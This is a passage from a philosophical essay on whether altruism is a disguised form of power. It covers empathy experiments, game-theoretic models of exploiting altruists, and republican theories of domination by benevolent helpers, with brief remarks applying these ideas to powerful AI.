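| **Elaine seemed similar (high empathy)** | 91% | 82% |

Observers who felt little empathy behaved as the distress theory predicts. Most helped when they had to keep watching otherwise, but only two of the eleven helped when they could leave. Observers who felt more empathy helped just as readily when they could leave as when they couldn't, which makes no sense if they only wanted to stop feeling upset.

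The groups were small, but a second experiment, with 48 students and a different method, gave similar results. Everyone took a placebo, and the researchers told some students that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. The first group tended to attribute their sympathy to the placebo and notice mainly their distress, while the second tended to attribute their distress to it and notice mainly their sympathy. Among those who noticed mainly distress, 75 per cent helped when escape was difficult and 33 per cent when it was easy. Among those who noticed mainly sympathy, 58 per cent helped when escape was difficult and 83 per cent when it was easy.

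These results do not yet refute the theory that helpers want power. Someone who wanted to feel powerful could not get that feeling by leaving, so she too would help when escape was easy. So would someone who wanted praise or wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (Batson et al., 1988) tested these possibilities. In one study, participants expected a chance to spare another person some shocks, and some of them then learned that the person would not receive any. Those who felt high empathy were about as pleased when the relief came without their help as when they had provided it. This result matches Butler's first observation, and it is hard to explain if they wanted to exercise power. In other studies, the researchers gave people a good excuse for not helping. People with little empathy used it, but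 those with more empathy mostly helped anyway, so they were probably not acting out of fear of guilt.

Several egoistic explanations remain. Observers who can leave the room may still expect the memory of Elaine to trouble them. To test this, in *Altruism or Psychological Escape*, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker (2009) led some participants to believe that they would soon forget about a person in need, and found that empathy still made them more willing to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed that empathy makes people see part of themselves in the other person, so that helping her is a way of helping themselves. They found that this sense of oneness predicted helping better than empathy did, though Batson's group did not find the same in its own experiments that year. An egoist can also say that each experiment involved a different selfish motive. No single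 study can exclude this, but the egoist has to change the explanation with each new result, while the hypothesis that empathy produces real concern for others predicted nearly all of the results in advance.

### Altruism as a mask

The students in these experiments had little power over anyone, and the computer scientist Wei Dai has suggested that human altruism may not survive great power. On this view, evolution made humans appear altruistic, and they stop once they have enough power to do without the appearance. Power may therefore reveal people's selfishness rather than cause it. Dai's main example is Mao Zedong, who struck people as a sincere idealist in his youth and later presided over massive abuses. If Dai is right, an artificial intelligence that faithfully carried out the wishes of very powerful people would do little for anybody else.

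One objection is that men like Julius Caesar rose by organising violence, not by being kind. Dai replies that the underlying disposition is to follow whatever morality the local culture teaches, as long as that helps one gain power. This disposition produces altruism only where the culture praises altruism.

Even if this is right, the word "mask" is misleading, because it implies pretense. A young revolutionary who really cares about hungry peasants and stops caring once he commands an army was not pretending before, whatever caused his concern to evolve. He was therefore not a hypocrite, despite the biologist Michael Ghiselin's 1974 line, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". Dai's suggestion is about how long altruism lasts, and it gives us no reason to think that a nurse on a night shift is secretly seeking power.

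Mao's career has other explanations. Power may change people who were sincere, ruthless people may be more likely to win it, and a ruler may go on believing that the killing serves some great good. Butler warned against judging human nature by exceptional people instead of by "the bulk of mankind", and absolute rulers are highly exceptional. As evidence on the other side, Dai mentions that billionaires spend a smaller share of their income on themselves than most people do, and that they supply much of the money for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. This isn't decisive, because giving money away also earns billionaires admiration, and they still have reputations to protect.

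Nietzsche's theory predicts nearly the opposite. If hurting people is a sign that we still lack power, rulers who feel secure should prefer to be kind to those who depend on them. A cruel dictator who feels secure would be evidence against Nietzsche, and a kind one would be evidence against Dai, so historians cannot use both kinds of ruler to support the claim that altruism is really about power.

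## When altruists are exploited

Ellsworth Toohey, the villain of *The Fountainhead*, urges people to be altruistic so that he can live off them. His plan could work even if most altruists sincerely want to help, as Batson's experiments suggest they do. Whether it works depends on how altruists respond to selfish people, and on whether they can stop giving to those who take advantage of them.

### How much altruism makes a victim

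In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values each of the other player's points at *w* times a point of its own cooperates with a cooperator only if *w* is above two thirds, but with a defector if *w* is above just one quarter. Cooperating with a defector takes less altruism because the agent loses 1 point and the other player gains 4, whereas when it cooperates with a cooperator, it loses 2 and the other player gains 3.

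An altruist is moderate here if *w* is between one quarter and two thirds, and strong if *w* is above two thirds. If two players meet once and each knows how altruistic the other is, they score as follows, with the left player's score given first.

| | Egoist | Moderate altruist | Strong altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Egoist** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **Moderate altruist** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
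| **Strong altruist** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Strong altruists do well together but get nothing from anyone else. Even a moderate altruist, with a *w* of one half, exploits them, because the 2 points it gains by defecting matter more to it than the 3 points the strong altruist loses. Two moderate altruists each want to do the opposite of what the other does, so if one can commit to defecting, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

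Toohey would have good reason to preach altruism to these players. An egoist gets 1 point from another egoist but 5 from anyone whose *w* is above one quarter, so he gains 4 points from each egoist he converts, whether the convert becomes a moderate or a strong altruist. But a strong altruist also benefits from making others strong altruists, because she then gets 3 points from each of them instead of 0. Someone who preaches altruism therefore doesn't necessarily mean to exploit his audience.

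A strong altruist who scores 0 against an egoist may have chosen correctly by her own values. If she is impartial (*w* = 1), she compares total points, and cooperating produced 5 while defecting would have produced 2. She would make the same choice again, even though the egoist exploits her by gaining from her cooperation while withholding his own.

### Helping someone who stops trying

People can also exploit a helper by staying in need. Suppose a woman can pay her unemployed brother's rent or refuse, and he can look for work or stop looking. The table shows how each of them ranks the outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with her ranking first.

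| | He looks for work | He stops looking |
|---|---|---|
| **She pays** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **She refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an altruist would rather support an unemployed man than refuse, whether or not he looks for work. He knows this, so he stops looking and lives on her money. She would get the outcome she likes best if he believed that she would pay only while he looked for work. But he doesn't believe it, because once he has stopped looking, refusing to pay would make them both worse off.

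The economist James Buchanan called this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay, which the *Independent Review* reprinted as *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (2025). He distinguished an active version, like the one above, from a passive one, in which the sister would rather not pay if her brother is looking for work. He then gets help only if he stops looking, which makes stopping more attractive. As ProMarket explains, Buchanan thought helpers need "strategic courage", which here means the sister would have to be willing to watch her brother lose his flat.

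Concern for the brother cannot by itself explain the sister's ranking. He would rather be idle at her expense than look for work, so if she cared only about his welfare, she would be glad to see him stop looking. She must also mind the cost or resent being used. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Buchanan assumed nothing about the helper's motives. If she is an altruist, the model reproduces his dilemma only if she also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return.

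Altruists can sometimes avoid the problem by acting last. Suppose a mother divides the family's income equally after her two children have earned it. Her selfish son could make £100 by ruining £150 worth of his sister's stock, but the family would have £50 less and his half would shrink by £25, so he leaves the stock alone. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem. Acting last doesn't help with the idle brother, because his sister cannot share out his free time. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, worked out when each order of moves lets the altruist get the outcome she most wants. She can get it by moving last only if the selfish people cannot change how much she must give up to make them better off. She can get it by moving first only if, at the margin, each selfish person's choices affect nobody's payoff but his own.

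### Altruists who cannot punish

Two altruists can create a Samaritan's dilemma for each other. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) describes an example from earlier work in which people who care about each other save too little for old age because each expects the other to help. They would all be better off if they could commit to not helping.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruism can harm everyone in a family. An altruist may waste resources to prevent later exploitation. For instance, a father who expects his son to keep asking for money may spend his savings on a boat he hardly wants, although both of them would have preferred him to keep the money for emergencies. Altruists also find it hard to enforce agreements, because they are reluctant to punish anyone who breaks them.

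Bernheim and Stark illustrated the problem of enforcement with a game that Alger and Weibull reconstruct. Two people each own a good and decide how much of it to give to the other. Both need some of each good, so they do best by sharing equally, which gives them about 0.71 units of welfare each. Without an agreement, two egoists keep almost everything and get only 0.32 each. Two mild altruists, who each value the other's welfare at one ninth of their own, keep 90 per cent and get 0.55 each.

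The altruists do better than the egoists without an agreement, so they have less to lose by breaking one. Suppose each pair agrees to share equally until somebody cheats, and then to go back to their old habits. The egoists will keep this agreement if the chance of another round is always at least about 25 per cent, while the altruists need a chance of about 33 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the egoists share equally and get 0.71 each. The altruists cannot trust each other to share equally, so they stay at 0.55, and both would be better off if they were both selfish.

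In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the effect of altruism depends on how much of it the players have. Suppose two players agree to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect forever after that. An egoist who cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so he will keep the agreement if he expects an average of at least one more round, which requires at least a 50 per cent chance of another round each time. A little altruism makes cheating less tempting, and at a *w* of one fifth, a chance of about 37 per cent is enough. But once *w* exceeds one quarter, the threat is no longer credible, because the victim would rather cooperate with a defector than defect against him. Alger and Weibull find that when *w* is between one quarter and two thirds, this agreement fails however likely another round is. Above two thirds, the players cooperate without any threat.

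Moderate altruists could still deter cheating, but they need a different punishment, one that they are willing to carry out. They could agree that anyone who cheats must cooperate from then on while the victim defects. With *w* at one half, both would do this willingly, since each prefers to defect against a cooperator and to cooperate with a defector. The cheat would get 0 points a round, which would deter him if another round is reasonably likely.

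The same difficulty arises in larger groups. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, studied a model in which people contribute effort to a shared project and can punish those who contribute little. Suppose members resent slackers with strength 0.5. If they have no general altruism, anyone who gives less than half of full effort is punished. If they value one another's welfare at a quarter of their own, a quarter of full effort is enough to avoid punishment. Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so contributions fall as altruism rises. Hwang and Bowles also cite an experiment in which more altruistic American students spent less on punishing low contributors. The effect was small, with spending falling by 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of altruism.

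Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, imagines islanders who finish their beers one at a time and either walk to a bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing always does more harm than walking, so a perfectly impartial islander walks. Slightly less altruistic islanders sometimes throw, and they deter one another poorly because they dislike throwing bottles back as punishment. Povey finds that the island generally stays clean only if the islanders are neither too selfish nor too altruistic.

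### Altruists who meet other altruists

Altruists do well if they mostly help one another. The biologist William Hamilton made this idea precise in 1964 for evolutionary altruism, which requires no motive. Suppose that an altruist pays a cost *c* in offspring to give its partner a benefit *b*, and that a selfish organism gives nothing. With probability *r*, the partner is of the same type because both inherited the trait from a common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is a random member of a population in which a fraction *p* are altruists. The expected results are:

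- for an altruist, *b* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c*
- for a selfish organism, *b* × (1 − *r*)*p*

The altruist's advantage is *rb* − *c*, so altruism spreads when *rb* is greater than *c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, *r* must exceed one third, which is true for full siblings, whose *r* is one half, but not for half-siblings, whose *r* is one quarter. Anything else that made altruists likely to meet one another would have the same effect as kinship.

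An agent that values another's welfare at *w* times its own follows the same formula, because it gives up *c* to provide *b* when *wb* is greater than *c*. According to Bergstrom's *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (2000), Hamilton himself proposed that natural selection would produce individuals who act as if they were maximising a weighted average of their own survival and their relatives', with closer relatives counting for more. The formula gives a single threshold only when *b* and *c* are fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma they depend on what the other player does, so *w* had two thresholds there.

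### Altruists who answer defection

Altruists who cannot choose their partners can still make their help conditional. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the four properties that Axelrod thought made strategies successful: never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy to understand.

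A ten-round match shows how much retaliation matters. A player who always cooperates scores 0 against one who always defects, and the defector scores 50. Tit for tat loses only the first round and then defects too, so it scores 9 and the defector 14. When two tit-for-tat players meet, they score 30 each, while two constant defectors score 10 each. In a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, tit for tat scores higher on average than defection once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the players. Gauthier's "constrained maximisers" follow a similar rule, cooperating only with people disposed to cooperate in return.

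Tit for tat copes badly with accidents. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A more forgiving player could overlook some defections, but not too many. An opponent who defects once gains 2 points. If he then goes back to cooperating, he loses 3 points in the next round unless she forgives him. Defecting therefore lowers his expected score as long as she forgives fewer than one defection in three.

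Later researchers looked for strategies that could recover from mistakes without inviting exploitation. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind but never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. One of these strategies, CAPRI, remembers the last three rounds. It cooperates with cooperators, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes a defection once and restores cooperation when it has the chance. In any other situation it defects.

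Tit for tat's success also depended on which programs it met. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. The successful ones still tended to reciprocate and not to defect first. But they also adapted to their surroundings and, contrary to Axelrod's advice, were slightly "envious", meaning they tried to outscore their opponents a little.

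### Extortion

For three decades, most researchers assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. Two players who always defect get 1 point a round. Press and Dyson found strategies by which one player can make her gain above that 1 point a fixed multiple of her opponent's gain, whatever he does. One that triples it works as follows:

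- After both players cooperate, she cooperates 11 times out of 13.
- After only her opponent defects, she cooperates half the time.
- After only she defects, she cooperates 7 times out of 26.
- After both defect, she always defects.

If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 points a round and she averages 3.73. She gains 2.73 points over mutual defection, three times his gain of 0.91. This is the best he can do, so if he simply adjusts his play to raise his own score, he will end up cooperating fully. Remembering more of the past doesn't help him. However, her greed has a limit, because the larger the multiple she demands, the less he gains by cooperating.

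A player facing an extortionate strategy can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will demand less. Press and Dyson note that this is futile if the extortioner has fixed her strategy and is no longer watching the game. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, paired people with computer players. The extortionate strategies earned more than the generous ones when the matches were long and people knew they were facing a computer.

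Tit for tat does not give in to extortion. Over a long match it makes both players' average scores equal. If an extortioner also makes its own gain three times its opponent's, both gains must be zero, so each player ends up with 1 point a round. Two extortioners playing each other also end up with 1 each, so extortion does badly once it becomes common. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed that extortion does not last in an evolving population. Extortioners do better when they come from a separate group and never play one another. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) suggests that this may matter for the relationship between a host species and the organisms living inside it.

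The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that generous strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones, do well in evolving populations. Generous strategies cooperate with cooperators, forgive some defections, and accept a lower score than their opponent's when cooperation breaks down. In all but the smallest populations, they can replace uncooperative strategies and resist being replaced. A generous player may lose to an extortioner but does very well against other generous players, and those matches matter more in a large population.

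The advantage of generosity depends on the rules of the game. *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014) reports a later study in which Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Selfish strategies then did better. As the rewards of cooperation grew, so did the temptation to take them without cooperating, and cooperation could eventually collapse.

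### The altruist's burden

Altruists sometimes complain that other people penalize them for their generosity. In 2010, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong writing as Roko argued in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* that markets reward people for being useful to strangers but charity does not. Someone who gives most of her income to an effective charity takes a lot from a few people, such as her partner, children and friends, to give a tiny amount to each of very many strangers. The people close to her notice and retaliate by thinking her strange or leaving her, while the strangers never learn that she exists.

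Roko's evidence is thin. It includes Roko's own strained relations with family and friends, and the case of an unnamed person working to prevent human extinction, whose partner wanted them to do less of it. Roko also cites psychology experiments in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private. Roko concedes that each study is only weak evidence.

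A commenter replied that partners and friends want attention and would resent time spent on anything else, so their annoyance has nothing to do with altruism. Another pointed out that people can find friends who admire giving. Roko later accepted that someone who gives away about 5 per cent of her income can do well for herself while doing some good, but maintained that the amount of giving that is best for her differs from what is best for the world.

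This last claim is plausible, but it describes a loss rather than exploitation. A family in a poor country that receives a mosquito net has not withheld any cooperation it owed the donor. Her friends gain nothing by avoiding her. If her partner objects because she gave away their joint savings without asking, the partner may have a stronger complaint than she does.

Donors can lower the cost by acting together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers causes that many people value somewhat, though less than their own pleasures. Suppose each of a thousand people values a pound spent on distant poverty as much as a penny spent on herself. None will give a pound alone. But if they all agree to give a pound on condition that the others do, each gives up £1 and gets something she values at £10. They can agree to this without becoming more altruistic, though they need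 a way to make sure everyone pays.

### Careful altruists and egoists

An altruist can refuse to be exploited without being less altruistic. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two cooperating players produce a total of 6 points a round, the total falls to 5 when one exploits the other. If an impartial agent can get an egoist to cooperate by playing tit for tat, she should do so for everyone's sake, including his. If he will defect whatever she does, retaliating reduces the total to 2, and she may do better to keep cooperating or find another partner.

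An egoist could also play tit for tat, and people might not be able to tell them from an altruist until the last round. If both players know that it is the last round and that nobody else will ever hear about it, the egoist defects, while a strong altruist still cooperates with another strong altruist.

Rand was right that people who never refuse a demand are easy to exploit. Her remedy was for each person to live for her own sake, but an unconditional cooperator in a tournament like Axelrod's needs only to stop cooperating with those who defect. A defector benefits from the 5 points he wins, but we can conclude that he was right to defect only if we already accept ethical egoism.

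## When help gives power over the person helped

Some people who say that altruism is domination mean that help puts the recipient in the helper's power, even if the helper never asks for anything back. In *The Gift* (1925, retranslated in 2016), Marcel Mauss studied societies in Polynesia, Melanesia and the American Northwest where people had to give, accept and reciprocate presents. He found traces of the same rules in the Lorraine of his childhood, where families that scrimped all year would spend everything on their guests at a wedding or funeral, because people had to give back more than they had received. Anyone who made no return became the giver's inferior, and Mauss thought that charity still wounds those who accept it. He noted that the word "gift" has meant both "present" and "poison" in the Germanic languages. In a foreword to Mauss's essay, Mary Douglas recalls that new staff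 at the charitable foundation where she worked for some years quickly learned that recipients do not like the giver.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that earlier theories of the gift had neglected time. In *Marginalia*, he puts the delay before a gift is returned, and the uncertainty about whether it will be, at the centre of his account. If I answer your present at once with an identical one, I have in effect handed it back. If I wait a few months, we can both regard our presents as generous, since neither of us was certain of a return. In the meantime I am in your debt, and may feel I should take your side in a quarrel. A rich man who keeps giving to neighbours who can never repay him may gain a loyal following without threatening anyone. He need not want power, although Hobbes and Nietzsche thought that givers do. Bourdieu explained such conduct by acquired dispositions rather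 than conscious intentions, so the rich man may sincerely believe he is just being generous.

But debts of this kind do not always lead to domination. According to a review of his book in La Vie des idées (2024), the sociologist Philippe Chanial replies to Bourdieu and others that domination is possible in every relationship but not inevitable. For example, two friends who take turns paying for dinner are always in debt to each other without either one dominating the other.

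Feeling inferior to a giver also differs from being in his power. A girl whose neighbour has bought her a piano may be embarrassed whenever they meet, but he cannot tell her what to study. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides recommended giving anonymously, in a passage that Religion News Service (2021) connects with Mauss. If the neighbour had done so, she would have nobody to feel inferior to. Anonymity would help her less if he were paying her school fees and could stop whenever he liked.

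### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" theory of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces the idea to the Romans, who imagined a slave whose master is kind, gentle and easily fooled. The slave does almost anything he wants, but the Romans still considered him unfree because he needs his master's permission to do it. People under a benevolent AI that could overrule them whenever it chose would be unfree for the same reason.

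*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak freely only because he allows it. Pettit counts four things as interference: removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another (for instance by adding a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination becomes a serious wrong to someone as a person when it affects a basic liberty, such as managing her own affairs, speaking, moving house or making contracts. By Pettit's test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

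Helpers can fail this test. Pettit imagines lifeguards hired by a council to watch a beach. He says they would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The council could prevent this by publishing rules for closing the water and hearing complaints, and the lifeguards would rescue just as many people.

Niko Kolodny objects to Pettit that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, since any group of people might join forces against any individual. Pettit answers that having a power differs from being able to acquire one. A master already has the power to sell his slave, while a person's neighbours would first have to organise, or at least realise what they could do together.

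Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person. Unlike domination, it depends on how the two people act and feel, so it is closer to the wound Mauss described. Pettit illustrates the difference with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were her only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed toward her and perhaps to regret his power. Pettit thinks she would still need the law to change.

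If Torvald would never interfere, whatever Nora did, she would have no practical reason to flatter him, and it is less clear what she would lose by being in his power. But she can't know this about him, and most people's goodwill depends partly on how others treat them. A wife who thinks she might lose her allowance has a reason to avoid arguments, even if her husband would never take it away. One can therefore want legal checks on kind people without accepting that power is objectionable even when its holder is certain never to use it.

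### Rulers and donors who know best

Immanuel Kant made a similar complaint about kind governments in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He called it "the greatest conceivable despotism" when a ruler treats his subjects as a father treats young children. The subjects of such a ruler have to rely on his judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all.

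Kant's claim is about rights, since the subjects of a purely paternal government have none. As a claim about suffering, it would be hard to believe, because a cruel tyrant makes people's lives much worse. Kant argued that no general law can rest on happiness, because people disagree about what it is and keep changing their views of it. He thought the law should let each person look for happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom.

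Kant also distinguished kind people from "gracious" ones, and thought that, strictly speaking, only someone whom nobody has a right to coerce can be gracious. Pettit's slave has a gracious master in this sense, whereas a tenant can take even a kind landlord to court. Yet Kant exempted the head of state from all coercion and held that subjects must obey even laws that will probably make them less happy, so his ruler has much the same power as the master. He also accepted that the poor depend on the will of the rich and that wives must obey their husbands, provided they are all equal as subjects before the law, but that kind of equality would not have helped Nora much.

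The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that private donors can acquire some of a paternal ruler's power. In *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), a Prindle Institute podcast interview about the book, she accepts that many donors have good motives and that their gifts can save lives. But she thinks philanthropy can still do harm by giving rich people control over matters that citizens should decide together, and by creating relationships in which recipients have to defer to donors about what is good for them.

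One of her examples is the Gates Foundation, which offered to help American states apply for federal education grants if they showed that they shared its priorities for school reform. This gave the foundation influence over public schools that no voter had given it, and nobody involved had to be selfish or corrupt for that to happen. Small donors seldom have the bargaining power to impose such conditions, or the means to check that recipients comply. Blunt (2022) goes further and calls the foundation's international giving a source of domination, because it gives the wealthy uncontrolled power over other people's basic interests. How far this is true in a particular country depends on whether its government could refuse the money or find it elsewhere.

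Saunders-Hastings suggests allowing tax deductions only for gifts without restrictions on their use. This would reduce donors' control over how recipients spend the money, but a school that needed next year's gift would still have a reason to please the donor.

### The rotten kid theorem

In *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), the economist Gary Becker proposed the rotten kid theorem, which shows how generosity can control someone who cares only about himself. A selfish child may do best by making the whole family richer if a parent will divide the family's income afterwards. For example, a son might spare his sister's stock because he expects their mother to share out what the family earns.

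Suppose a parent has an income of 100 and her selfish child has 20, and she always splits their combined income equally. The child can gain 10 by doing something that costs her 30, such as selling her car cheaply to a friend. She splits the money after he acts.

| | Child refrains | Child acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent's income** | 100 | 70 |
| **Child's income** | 20 | 30 |
| **Parent's transfer to child** | 40 | 20 |
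| **Each ends with** | 60 | 50 |

Without the transfers, the child would sell the car and have 30 instead of 20. With them, he ends up 10 worse off if he sells it, so he keeps it. He would even give up 10 of his own to bring her 30, since they would then have 70 each. Her transfers now control how he acts. He behaves as if he cared about her, and she doesn't have to threaten him or even know what he was considering.

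So far the child can predict exactly what she will do, because she follows a fixed rule. Her power is much greater if she can change his share at will. He has 60 with her money and 20 without it, so to keep her support he would accept any demand that he minds less than losing 40. She could make him study law or break off an engagement. If she never makes such a demand, she is in the position of the kindly master.

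The theorem holds only if the parent moves last, each person's share grows with the family's income, and the parent is rich enough to keep giving no matter what the child does. She loses control over him once she is no longer the richer of the two. Suppose he could gain 50 by costing her 60, leaving him with 70 and her with 40. He would keep it all, since she can give him money but can't make him give any back.

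It can also fail if the child cares about something besides money. Say he can earn 20 in a summer job, but a free summer is worth 15 to him. If he works, he ends up with 60. If he stays at home, the parent splits her 100 equally, and he has 50 plus the summer, or 65 in all. He stays at home, although the family loses 20 and he gains only 15 worth of leisure. The parent could correct for this by counting the summer as part of his share. She would then keep 57.50 and give him 42.50, which with the summer comes to 57.50. He would prefer to work and have 60.

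This correction works because the summer is worth the same to him however much money he has. If idleness makes money more useful to him, perhaps because he takes up skiing, a parent who cares about his happiness may want to give him a larger share, and he may gain by staying at home. Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) worked out how general the theorem can be. For the theorem to hold, each child's welfare must have the form *A* × *x* + *B*, where *x* is the money the child has to spend (Bergstrom, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, 2005). The family members' actions may change *A* and *B*, and *B* may differ from child to child, but *A* must be the same for all of them. Otherwise a child might choose something that lowers the family's income but makes an extra dollar raise his happiness more than it would raise his sister's, and so get a larger share of the smaller total.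 *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) proves the theorem under a weaker condition on the children, but only for parents who treat one child's welfare as a substitute for another's.

Saving also causes problems for the theorem. In *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Bruce and Waldman (1986) point out that children may overspend early on to receive larger transfers later. Bergstrom adds that the theorem can fail badly when families choose between distinct options, such as whether to move or have a child. So in real families, a generous parent has less control over her children than Becker's model suggests, and a child who knows how she will react has some control over her.

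### Where the power comes from

The parent has power over her child because he has only 20 and no one else to help him, not because she is altruistic. A selfish parent with the same 100 could offer him 40 if he studied law, and he would have the same reason to obey. If an aunt would bring him up to 50 whenever his mother cut him off, he would give up no more than 10 to keep his mother's money.

In *Donation without Domination* (2018), Robert Taylor applies this reasoning to charity. He quotes Pettit's earlier warning that someone who desperately needs a rich benefactor will put up with petty interference and do anything to placate him. Taylor agrees that this happens when there are few donors. In the 1880s, the industrialist George Pullman built a town in Illinois for his workers, with good houses, free schools, smallpox vaccination and a lake. He also banned alcohol, inspected homes for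 cleanliness, restricted speech and the press, and kept other charities out. Taylor thinks donors would lose this kind of power if poor people could choose among many donors. He wants the state to subsidise a range of charities, tell people where else they can go, and stop charities from colluding.

Pettit and other republicans usually prefer an unconditional basic income, which leaves neither a donor nor an official free to decide who deserves help. Pettit (2007) argues in *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?* that people who claim a universal right do not have to present themselves as a separate class that depends on others' goodwill. Mauss defended social insurance in a similar way. He thought that employers and the community still owed a worker some security after paying his wages, because the worker had given them his life and labour. Taylor worries that a basic income gives voters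 and officials too much power. But competition between charities does little for a person who needs insulin tonight, and a right to insulin would protect her better.

The power comes partly from unequal wealth and partly from the dependence that help can create. If the child rents a flat because he expects to have 60, his mother can harm him more by leaving him with 20 than if she had never helped. A rich parent who ignores him doesn't gain this power. But the Samaritan's dilemma shows that love can make it harder for her to carry out a threat. Pettit would reply that her love is part of her will, so the child still depends on her will.

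### A loan, a scholarship and an operation

Suppose a woman lends a friend £6,000 to train as an electrician. If their contract requires him to repay £100 a month for five years, she can sue him for a missed payment but cannot demand anything else. If he has to repay the whole sum whenever she asks, he has a reason to keep her happy, perhaps by laughing at her jokes or lending her his van. A bank that wanted only profit would have the same power on the same terms. The loan has an advantage over a gift, since he can pay it off and stop feeling indebted. It can also make him less dependent on everyone, because once qualified he can earn a living without further help. Someone who enjoyed being needed might have offered to pay his rent instead, which would have kept him dependent.

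The training was his idea, and she helped him with a goal he had already chosen. An altruist does not have to decide what is good for the person she helps. Scholarships are often less respectful. *Private virtues, public vices* (Boesch, 2024), a review of Saunders-Hastings's book, discusses her example of a scholarship that forbids students to drink alcohol or have guests in their rooms and imposes a curfew. Saunders-Hastings calls these conditions paternalistic even if the students have other ways to pay for college. Her definition of paternalism is wider than the usual one because it covers attempts to influence people as well as to restrict them. The attempt must also express the judgement that the other person is less able to choose well for herself.

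Boesch doubts that such a judgement is always insulting. A donor might fund scholarships at a college with a strong liberal arts course because she believes students can see the course's value only after taking it. She might say the same about the curfew. The scholarships seem harmless, since they add an option and leave the student to run her own life. But the curfew restricts choices that most adults make for themselves every evening, so a donor needs a better reason for it than her own experience of college.

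A scholarship donor can be paternalistic without dominating the student. If he publishes the rules in advance and cannot change them, and the student has two other offers, she is free to turn the money down. Another donor might impose no rules but keep the right to stop paying at any time. He expresses no low opinion of the student's judgement, yet once she has started her degree and has no other funds, she has good reason to avoid displeasing him. Her agreement to these terms does little to protect her if she had no other way to go to college.

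Forced medical treatment is harder to defend. Suppose a surgeon is certain that a woman will die unless he amputates her foot. She understands this and refuses. He sedates her and operates anyway, wanting only to save her life. His motive is altruistic, but he has compelled her to be happy in his way, which Kant said nobody may do. Arguably, he should have served her own ends with her consent, but his failure to do so doesn't show that his motive was selfish.

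If she had been unconscious and had left no instructions, the surgeon would not have overruled any decision of hers by operating. If she had been delirious, someone else would have had to decide for her until she recovered, and a second doctor or a court could have reviewed that decision. A competent patient needs a legally enforceable right to refuse treatment. The surgeon can still try to persuade her, as long as he doesn't exaggerate the danger.

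Where patients have no right to refuse surgery, a surgeon who operates for the fee and one who operates out of concern both dominate them, because the surgeon alone decides whether to operate. The caring surgeon will perform fewer needless operations, which is a very good reason to prefer him, but his patients would still be safer if they could refuse.

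## What self-interest would be in an artificial agent, and where it would come from

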